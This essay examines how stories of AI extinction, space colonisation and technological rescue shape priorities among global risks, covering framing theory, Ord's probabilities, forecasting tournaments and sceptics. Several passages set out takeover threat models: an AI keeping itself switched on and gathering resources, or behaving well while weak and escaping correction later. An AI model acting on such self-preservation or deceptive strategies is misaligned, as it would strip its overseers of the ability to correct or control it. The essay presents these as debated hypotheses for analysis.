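# Stories of extinction and technological rescue, and how they affect priorities among global risks

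## The three kinds of story, and how stories can affect priorities

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously damage human well-being across the world, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Three kinds of story about the future recur in writing about these dangers. In one, AI far more capable than any human kills everyone. In another, settlers on other planets keep the species going whatever happens to Earth. In the third, new technology, above all AI, removes the dangers on Earth. The stories compete for attention and sometimes for money, and people disagree about whether telling them changes how societies rank the dangers.

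### Catastrophic, existential, superintelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Permanence matters more than the number of dead. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, and so would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, but Bostrom classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it left billions of people alive.

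The US Code limits existential risk to outcomes that result in human extinction, which excludes an everlasting dictatorship. It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. In an argument about "existential risk from AI", one person may therefore mean extinction while the other means a permanent loss of human control.

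Superintelligence has an even less settled meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom used the word for an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from doing original science to showing good judgment and dealing with others. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, set a somewhat lower bar, requiring only that an AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

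The US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI in general since President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Its full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, takes its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. In the order, Trump also asks his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days. Outside the executive branch, most people who argue about extinction still use "superintelligence"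 roughly as Bostrom did.

### Extinction, escape and rescue

The extinction story starts from a claim about machines that design machines. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (written in 1965, published in 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea that thinking machines would at some stage take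 control back to Alan Turing in 1951. In a 1959 lecture, which Stafforini excerpts, Good already wrote that an explosion of machine design might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. An extinction warning, in the modern sense, is a public statement that AI may kill all or nearly all humans.

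In the escape story, humanity survives because it no longer lives in one place. Louis Halle, a former State Department official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that colonies in space would keep humanity safe if a global nuclear war broke out on Earth. A disaster that destroyed one settlement would leave the others standing. The link between space travel and human survival is older than Halle's article, though some accounts credit him with it. *Colonies in Space* (Heppenheimer, 1977) opened with the plot of the 1951 film *When Worlds Collide*, which was based on a 1933 novel. In the film, an astronomer finds a planet on course to hit Earth and builds a spaceship that carries a remnant of humanity to a green new world. The L5 Society, formed in 1975 to promote settlements in orbit, had a less drastic version of the story. According to a book review in The Space Review, its members answered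 the Club of Rome's forecasts that resource depletion would doom humankind by pointing to the resources of the solar system.

In the third story, the rescue takes place on Earth. In 1966 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, published the essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* and made the phrase "technological fix" famous. Weinberg argued that social problems are hard because solving them means changing how very many people behave. Technical problems are easier to define, and fewer people have to agree before somebody solves them, so it may help to turn social problems into technical ones. He suggested that the intrauterine device might slow population growth where exhortation had failed, and that the hydrogen bomb came close to a fix for war by making war too terrible to start. He granted that fixes leave deeper causes in place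 and can create new problems, and valued them partly because they give society more time. His example of the bomb also shows that some people may see a technology as a fix while others see it as an existential risk.

Good belongs in this third tradition too. The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." As the filmmaker James Barrat noted, writers who quote the passage on the intelligence explosion mostly omit this sentence. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat read it as a product of the Cold War. Good thought that the arms race, pollution and war had become too complex for human minds, and had already seen computing machines help to win one war. Good expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might solve these, along with the ones "created by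 microbes and men". By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This change turned a rescue story into an extinction story. In both stories the machine is enormously powerful, but they differ on whether anyone will control it.

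### How a story could change priorities

Some writers assume that such stories have practical effects. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argued that common narratives about AI, both utopian and dystopian, shape how societies negotiate the technology and so materially affect its design, use and regulation. Rehak based this argument on an analysis of the narratives and did not measure anyone's opinions. A possible historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The historian Peter Westwick, quoted in The Space Review, held that a sense of impending crisis in human society, spread through the L5 Society and science-fiction circles, helped lead to the programme. If he is right, a story about human survival influenced military spending. Whether warnings about AI could have a similar effect depends on how stories change priorities,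 and social scientists have proposed several explanations that do not all make the same predictions.

Agenda-setting is the simplest way stories can affect priorities. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, then measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The two rankings correlated almost perfectly, at about 0.97. McCombs and Shaw conceded that a correlation could not prove that the press had set the voters' agenda. A decade later, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed people doctored television newscasts over several days and found that extra stories on a problem did make viewers rate it as more important. On this account, the news changes an issue's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how much it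 counts when people choose what matters most. More frequent extinction warnings should therefore lead more people to name AI when pollsters ask about the most important problems, even if they don't think extinction is any likelier. Because most people name only a few problems, another problem will then fall in the ranking, even if nobody cares less about it.

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame something is to make some aspects of it more salient than others, and so promote a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in 1981 how strong the effect of framing can be. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the safe programme as saving 200 lives, 72% of respondents chose it over a gamble. When they said that 400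 people would die under it, 22% did. If framing is what counts, the number of extinction warnings matters less than how they present the risk. A warning that presents AI as a weapon in the wrong hands suggests export controls and secrecy, while one that presents it as something no one can control suggests a ban. Either could draw attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs, because those problems call for other remedies.

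A name can also work as a frame. The executive order states that "Super Intelligence" better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, and Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to shift increasingly negative public views of AI. The older name, "artificial intelligence", also had a purpose. Rehak noted that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced it in 1955 in a proposal for research money.

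Stories can affect how probable a risk seems through the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment they read out lists of names containing, for example, 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and about four in five listeners wrongly thought that the group with the famous names was larger. Nobody can remember human extinction, so people judging the risk from AI must rely on how easily they can imagine it. More warnings should raise their estimates of the danger, and vivid warnings should raise them most. A detailed scenario or a film should have more effect than a one-sentence statement, even one signed by many professors. This is a problem for anyone who wants accurate beliefs, because adding detail to a scenario can only make it less probable.

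Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein extended this idea to whole societies in 1999. In an availability cascade, people voice a fear, which makes it more available to others, who then voice it in turn. The process is partly informational, because people who know little take others' alarm as evidence, and partly reputational, because people with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists or companies that try to start a cascade on purpose. Their leading case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over buried chemical waste. Public alarm there in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped bring about a costly federal clean-up law, although in their view the evidence of harm to residents stayed weak. Applied to AI, the theory implies that concern would grow unevenly. Warnings might multiply for years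 with little effect, then spread rapidly once enough respected people had joined in. People would express more alarm in public than they felt in private, and the mood could change quickly if prominent doubters spoke up. The theory doesn't show whether the fear is justified, since a cascade can form around a real danger or around the belief that a real danger is imaginary.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader framework called the social amplification of risk. It compares information about a hazard to a signal passing through relay stations. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends each strengthen or weaken the information before passing it on. Its volume matters, as do its drama, its symbolism and how much experts dispute it. The responses then spread in what Kasperson and colleagues called ripples, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust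 of related technologies. On this view, more extinction warnings might produce hostility to data centres or to medical software that no one claims endangers humanity. Editors could also weaken the warnings by treating them as advertising. Because the framework can fit almost any outcome after the fact, it works better as a checklist of where to look than as a forecast.

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis gives the clearest prediction of how extinction stories affect concern about other dangers. In a 2006 article on why global warming did not frighten people more, the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when concern about one hazard rises, concern about others falls. She cited research in which Argentine farmers worried less about the climate as they grew more worried about politics, though the climate risk had not fallen. Weber distinguished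 worry from a calculated estimate of risk and thought that worry did more to move people to act. If she is right, new extinction warnings should reduce worry about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change without changing people's estimates of those risks. Researchers have since tested the idea.

Most of these mechanisms also apply to escape and rescue stories, though the direction of the effect may differ. News about a coming cure for climate change can make people think about climate change more but worry about it less. Rescue stories also raise the problem of moral hazard, economists' term, familiar from insurance, for taking less care because one expects protection from the consequences.

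### Likelihood, concern and priority

The theories disagree partly because they are about different things. Availability concerns believed likelihood, or how probable a person thinks an event is. In discussions of AI, people often express this as a "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Weber's argument is about concern, or how much the danger troubles someone. McCombs and Shaw studied something closer to priority, or how a risk ranks when it competes with others for money, votes or effort.

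A person may rank the same risks very differently by likelihood, worry and funding priority. Suppose a pollster asks Ana, a nurse, about three disasters, each of which would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 50 years. She estimates the chance of each, rates her worry from 0 to 10, and divides $100 of public money among efforts to prevent them.

| Danger | Chance | Worry | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
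| AI | 10% | 3 | $10 |
| Nuclear war | 6% | 8 | $30 |
| Pandemic | 4% | 5 | $60 |

Ana thinks AI is the global risk most likely to kill people. She fears nuclear war most because she grew up near a missile base, and she would spend the most on pandemics because she has seen vaccines work and doubts that any agency would know what to do with money for AI safety. It is not irrational for her to hold all three views. Pollsters would describe her as alarmed about AI if they asked only about probabilities, but as indifferent to it if they asked only about spending.

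Suppose Ana hears extinction warnings for a year. Her estimate for AI doubles to 20% and her worry about it rises from 3 to 6, but her worry about nuclear war stays at 8 and she divides the money as before. The warnings have persuaded and upset her without reducing her concern or money for the other dangers. Crowding out is a loss of concern or resources for one danger because another has gained them. Here, it would mean that her worry about nuclear war, or her money for it, fell because of the warnings. A fall in worry would be easier to interpret than a fall in money. All three worry scores can rise together, so a fall in one would be evidence for a finite pool of worry. The $100 is fixed, so if Ana gives more of it to AI she must give less to something else, however much she still worries about the other dangers.

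## The case for putting extinction by AI at the front of public attention

Since money spent on AI risk has to come from something else, people who want to put it first need to show that it deserves priority over other serious dangers. They start from the fact that nobody recovers from extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, pointed out that it also leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. Engineers made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes, but precautions against extinction have to work the first time. On this view, a small chance of extinction can deserve more effort than a much larger chance of a disaster that humanity would survive.

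In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) responded to the common objection that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. They argued that nobody knows how long it will take to make such a system safe, and that the safety work may take longer than building it. If so, waiting for clearer signs would mean starting that work too late.

Advocates also argue that the danger is neglected. This matters to their case because an extra person can usually achieve more on a problem that few people work on than on one that already has many. The Ethics Centre, an Australian nonprofit, contrasted AI with climate change, which is measured with thermometers, satellites and ice cores and addressed by international institutions. Grey and Segerie reproduced a scorecard from summer 2025 in which the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on their plans for existential safety.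 None got better than a D, although companies were predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, within the decade. The institute is not a neutral grader, because it campaigns on this issue.

The argument for public attention is that competing companies can't easily slow down alone, so governments would have to make them, and governments rarely impose large costs on an industry unless voters or respected experts demand it. Governments do sometimes act on a risk without public pressure. Astronomers, funded largely by NASA, have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, though few voters asked for it. But tracking asteroids is cheap and harms no industry, whereas restricting AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, which makes it more plausible that public pressure is necessary.

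### From a book to a petition

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument from a small circle of researchers to a wide readership and added several steps to Good's account of an intelligence explosion. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. A system with a badly chosen goal might therefore behave well while it was weak and stop behaving well once nobody could correct it. In the standard example, a machine told to make paperclips kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. A machine could do this without hating anyone if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its makers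 intended.

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, did not, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

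Altman did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on May 30, 2023. Its 22 words began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The statement did not commit its signatories to stopping anything or to any particular probability of extinction, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign.

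The statement's organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, according to an introduction quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. Many researchers might worry privately but each assume that colleagues would think them foolish for saying so. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, the organisers were trying to start an availability cascade by publishing a list of names that removed the reputational risk of joining in.

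In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of a Berkeley research institute that has warned about AI for two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Bostrom had argued that disaster was a serious possibility, but Yudkowsky and Soares treated it as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. They argued that engineers train these systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026) reported a survey of people who went to hear Soares at the Harvard Book Store in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such an event are not typical of the public, and they may have held these views before they arrived.

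The Future of Life Institute returned on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) with a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026, its *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

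Campaigners had moved in two and a half years from requesting a pause to demanding a prohibition, and the warnings continued into September 2026. But they gave extinction less prominence. The 2025 demand does not mention it, and the note above the demand lists it last, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. This made it easier for people who care more about jobs or children than about extinction to sign, so a signature on the 2025 statement is weaker evidence that the signer believes there is a risk of extinction than a signature on the 2023 one.

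### The absence of climate change

Critics soon noticed that the 2023 statement left out climate change. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They said that catastrophic climate change had "very likely already begun", the pandemic was still going on, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They doubted that extinction by AI was equally pressing. Sasha Luccioni, who led climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to put AI on the same level as "climate change and pandemics", because those were already affecting millions of people. The signatories had not compared AI with climate change. Luccioni's objection applies equally to pandemics, but her slip indicates how strongly people expect climate change on any list of global dangers.

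Leaving climate change out of the statement is hard to justify by the odds of extinction. Most researchers who study the question think climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone, but they think the same of nuclear war, which the statement includes. The words "such as" also leave the list open, and climate scientists were among those who signed. Some supporters guessed that the omission was tactical, because climate change divides American politics and many people who might sign a warning about AI would refuse to rank it with climate change. Hinton did compare the two publicly, telling Reuters earlier that May that he did not want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that people know they need to stop burning carbon to address climate change, but nobody knows what to do about AI.

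### Ranking the dangers with numbers

A standard way to compare dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the loss it would cause. This gives an expected value, here the expected number of deaths. The best-known probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put the total from all risks at about 1 in 6. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) notes that Ord meant these numbers to show only the right order of magnitude. His estimates also cover outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but for simplicity the example below treats each estimate as a chance of extinction.

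Multiplying the probability of extinction by a world population of 8 billion gives the expected deaths from extinction. The fourth column adds a smaller disaster for each danger. These are invented for illustration, except for the 5 billion deaths from nuclear war, which are based on a published model of the famine after a war between the United States and Russia.

| Danger | Chance of extinction (Ord) | Expected deaths from extinction | Smaller disaster (illustrative) | Total expected deaths |
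|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 800 million | 10% chance of 500 million deaths | 850 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 267 million | 20% chance of 500 million deaths | 367 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 20% chance of 5 billion deaths | 1,008 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 50% chance of 200 million deaths | 108 million |

AI ranks first by chance of extinction, with nuclear war and climate change tied for last. Nuclear war ranks first by total expected deaths because, in this example, a disaster that kills 5 billion people is 200 times as likely as extinction, which would kill 8 billion, less than twice as many.

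This ranking is also sensitive to its assumptions. Nuclear war ranks above AI only if its probability exceeds about 17%. Scientists disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite another team that predicts much less. If the war killed 1 billion people instead of 5 billion, its expected deaths would fall to 208 million and it would drop to third place.

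Expected deaths measure how large a danger is, not where money would do the most good. Suppose a billion dollars could lower the chance of extinction by AI by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the same billion lowered the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people from 20% to 19%, it would save 50 million. People who favor spending on AI risk because it is neglected are betting that early spending buys unusually large reductions in risk. They may be right, but nobody has a good way to measure how much risk past spending has removed.

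AI returns to first place by a wide margin if people who have not been born yet also count. Longtermism is the view that they should count for a great deal. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. The expected loss from AI then rises to about 101 billion lives, and the loss from nuclear war to only about 2 billion, because only extinction would prevent all those future lives. If the number of future lives is large enough, deaths from smaller disasters hardly affect the ranking, which follows each risk's chance of causing extinction.

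Some critics object to what longtermists include in that future. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that many leading advocates are mostly concerned with future digital minds, and would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared so long as it left conscious successors with the right qualities. According to Torres, they fear an AI that replaces humanity and then creates nothing of value. Torres quoted several philosophers and technologists who write this way, but acknowledged that not every signatory of the 2023 statement shares the view. The case for prioritizing extinction by AI does not depend on it. In the table, extinction by AI accounts for 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so anyone who cares only about those people still has reason to worry.

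Other critics distrust the multiplication itself. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes it the top priority, and no evidence about the probability can change the answer. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on an enormous future to make up for a tiny chance, but it has less force against Ord, who puts the chance at 1 in 10. Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that expected values are hard to justify when the uncertainty is this deep, and that fields such as disaster reduction and climate science have better methods. They also warned of "response risk", the danger that the response to a threat does serious harm of its own. For example, a government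 that believes everyone may die could use that belief to justify emergency powers or a pre-emptive attack.

### Where the probabilities come from

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The organisers rewarded both good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a lesser catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. For extinction by AI alone, the medians were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

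Those numbers would reorder the table again. With the experts' 3%, AI's total falls to 290 million expected deaths, behind engineered pandemics. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it falls to about 80 million, below climate change. The comparison is skewed a little against AI, since both groups also gave engineered pandemics a lower chance than Ord did. Still, AI's expected death toll changes about tenfold depending on which careful source is used, and the difference between the experts and the superforecasters accounts for a large part of that.

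The tournament's short-range questions that have already resolved offer a partial test of which group deserves more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Language models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group predicted, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence that powerful AI is far away. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

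None of these estimates has a base rate, meaning a record of how often similar events have happened, because no species has ever built a machine cleverer than itself. Natural dangers do have one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century that limit comes to about 1 in 8,700, and Ord's figure for AI is nearly 900 times higher. Estimates for AI have to rely on judgment, which can depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording.

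Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this spread, which runs from AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. Their views fell into two clusters. People in one saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which its owners could always switch off, and they mostly thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who thought the danger unlikely still wanted somebody to work on it.

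Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field inferred that better explanation might reduce the disagreement. But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it, so the causation could easily run the other way. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. With a response rate of 10%, the survey is more useful for showing what experts disagree about than how many are on each side.

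### Doubts about whether the danger is real

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been millions of similar ones, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no such precedents or laws to work from, so their estimates are guesses expressed as precise numbers. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper, compares AI to electricity. A new model may appear overnight, but hospitals, factories and governments take years or decades to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that delay gives societies time to notice failures and strengthen their defences. But if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can show that it is low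 either, and people who fear an irreversible loss will conclude that they should act cautiously anyway.

Richards and colleagues made a more direct case that the probability is low. They argued that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines ran every mine, power station and chip factory. People would see such an economy coming and could stop at many points along the way. Bostrom would reply that a capable system could see those points too and behave well until it had passed them. Commercial pressure could also carry companies past several of them even if the machines weren't plotting, because each step towards automation would be profitable.

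The most sweeping attack is on the intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that sixty years after Good's paper nobody had seen a system keep improving itself. Attempts to produce this had made small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers had invented every important new design. El Louadi supported the argument with two unconvincing charts. One shows progress as a smooth line, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power with a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it could not have shown a sudden take-off. The other shows yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose almost fivefold, but gains have to shrink as models get close to full marks.

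El Louadi's central claim, which is narrower than the charts suggest, is that no system has kept improving itself without people directing the work. AI that helps its developers does not refute this, and such AI already exists. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests pick out the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini itself, which cut the training time by about 1%. People had chosen the problem and the tests, so this was still far from the loop that Good described.

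No such loop had appeared by November 2025, when El Louadi was writing, but that is weak evidence about what comes later. Good expected an explosion only once a machine was better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close. Even with such a machine, the process would keep accelerating only if each generation sped up the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. An explosion also wouldn't determine the resulting systems' goals, so someone who sees AI as a controllable tool could expect an explosion and still expect people to stay in charge.

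## The case for settling other planets as insurance against extinction

Working on one danger at a time leaves humanity exposed to the others, including some that nobody has thought of. Supporters of space settlement propose insuring against all of them by establishing a population on another planet that could survive without Earth.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper about looking for alien civilizations, argued that a single self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would "immunize the species" against war on Earth, climate change and even an asteroid impact, and that colonists could later repopulate the Earth. A colony would be useful even if nobody could predict which disaster would come. The argument is stronger over long periods because small risks add up. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year has about a 63%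 chance of happening at least once in 10,000 years.

A colony would preserve the species but save very few people. If Earth's 8 billion people died and a million settlers lived, about one person in 8,000 would have survived. Someone who values only people alive today has little reason to fund that. The case for a colony therefore depends far more on the value of future generations than the case for preventing extinction by AI does, since the latter would also save people alive today.

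### A backup on Mars or industry in orbit

In the 1970s, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill turned space settlement into a serious engineering proposal, and his designs inspired the L5 Society. He wanted people to live inside huge orbiting cylinders, built from material mined on the Moon, that would rotate to simulate gravity. His main argument was about limits to growth rather than survival. He thought solar power and lunar ore would let industry and population expand without ruining Earth.

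In 2001 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told a British newspaper that he didn't expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space, because too many accidents can befall life on a single planet. In 2016 he added that people would have to be very careful in the meantime, because he didn't expect a self-sustaining colony for at least a hundred years.

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, turned this argument into a corporate goal. His biographer Walter Isaacson told PBS (2023) that the fragility of human consciousness was one of Musk's three reasons for going to Mars. At a conference in Mexico in 2016, Musk said that humanity could either stay on Earth until some extinction event or become a multiplanetary species. He estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people and take 40 to 100 years from the first flights.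 He considers a city self-sustaining if it would survive after ships from Earth stopped coming.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, is closer to O'Neill. In 2019 he described a future with a trillion people living in giant space stations, heavy industry moved off Earth, and the planet used mostly for homes and light industry. The science writer Adam Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, reported that Bezos sees the alternative as population control, rationing and "stagnation". Bezos dislikes the idea of Mars as a plan B and calls Earth by far the best planet in the solar system. Unlike Musk, who wants a copy of civilization in case Earth fails, he wants to stop growth from spoiling Earth. His stations could also serve as insurance, but only if they could survive without Earth, and moving factories into orbit would make Earth and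 the stations more dependent on each other.

### When the insurance would pay

A colony would prevent extinction only if it became self-sufficient before disaster struck Earth and escaped that disaster. Turyshev (2026) expresses these conditions as a formula in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study. Once a colony is running, it lowers the risk of extinction by the probability that everyone on Earth dies, multiplied by the probability that the colony survives if they do. The second probability may be much lower than the colony's odds of surviving an ordinary century, because an event that kills everyone on Earth also ends all help from Earth and may reach the colony.

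Self-sufficiency is hard because a colony fails when it runs out of any one essential product. A town on Mars could grow all its own food and still fail for lack of computer chips, medicines or airlock seals. Turyshev modelled a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year and found that it would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year. Making that equipment on site would raise the settlement's average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and the factories would themselves need spare parts. Even *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), which favours rapid industrial growth in space, conceded that colonies on Mars won't make humanity a multiplanetary species while they depend on Earth.

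The benefit also depends on how soon a colony becomes independent of Earth. Turyshev imagined a 1% chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next hundred years, spread evenly, and a colony that would survive such a loss 90% of the time. If the colony were independent today, it would cut the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If independence took 30 years, the reduction would be only 0.63 points, because the colony could not help with a disaster before then. On Hawking's timetable, the colony would not reduce the risk over that century.

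### Which disasters a colony would survive

Asteroid impacts are the strongest example for the argument, because an asteroid that hit Earth would leave Mars untouched. But impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen only about once in 100 million years, and deflecting an asteroid is much cheaper than founding a civilization on another planet. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes. Deflection needs years of warning, so a colony would still be useful insurance against a comet detected too late to deflect.

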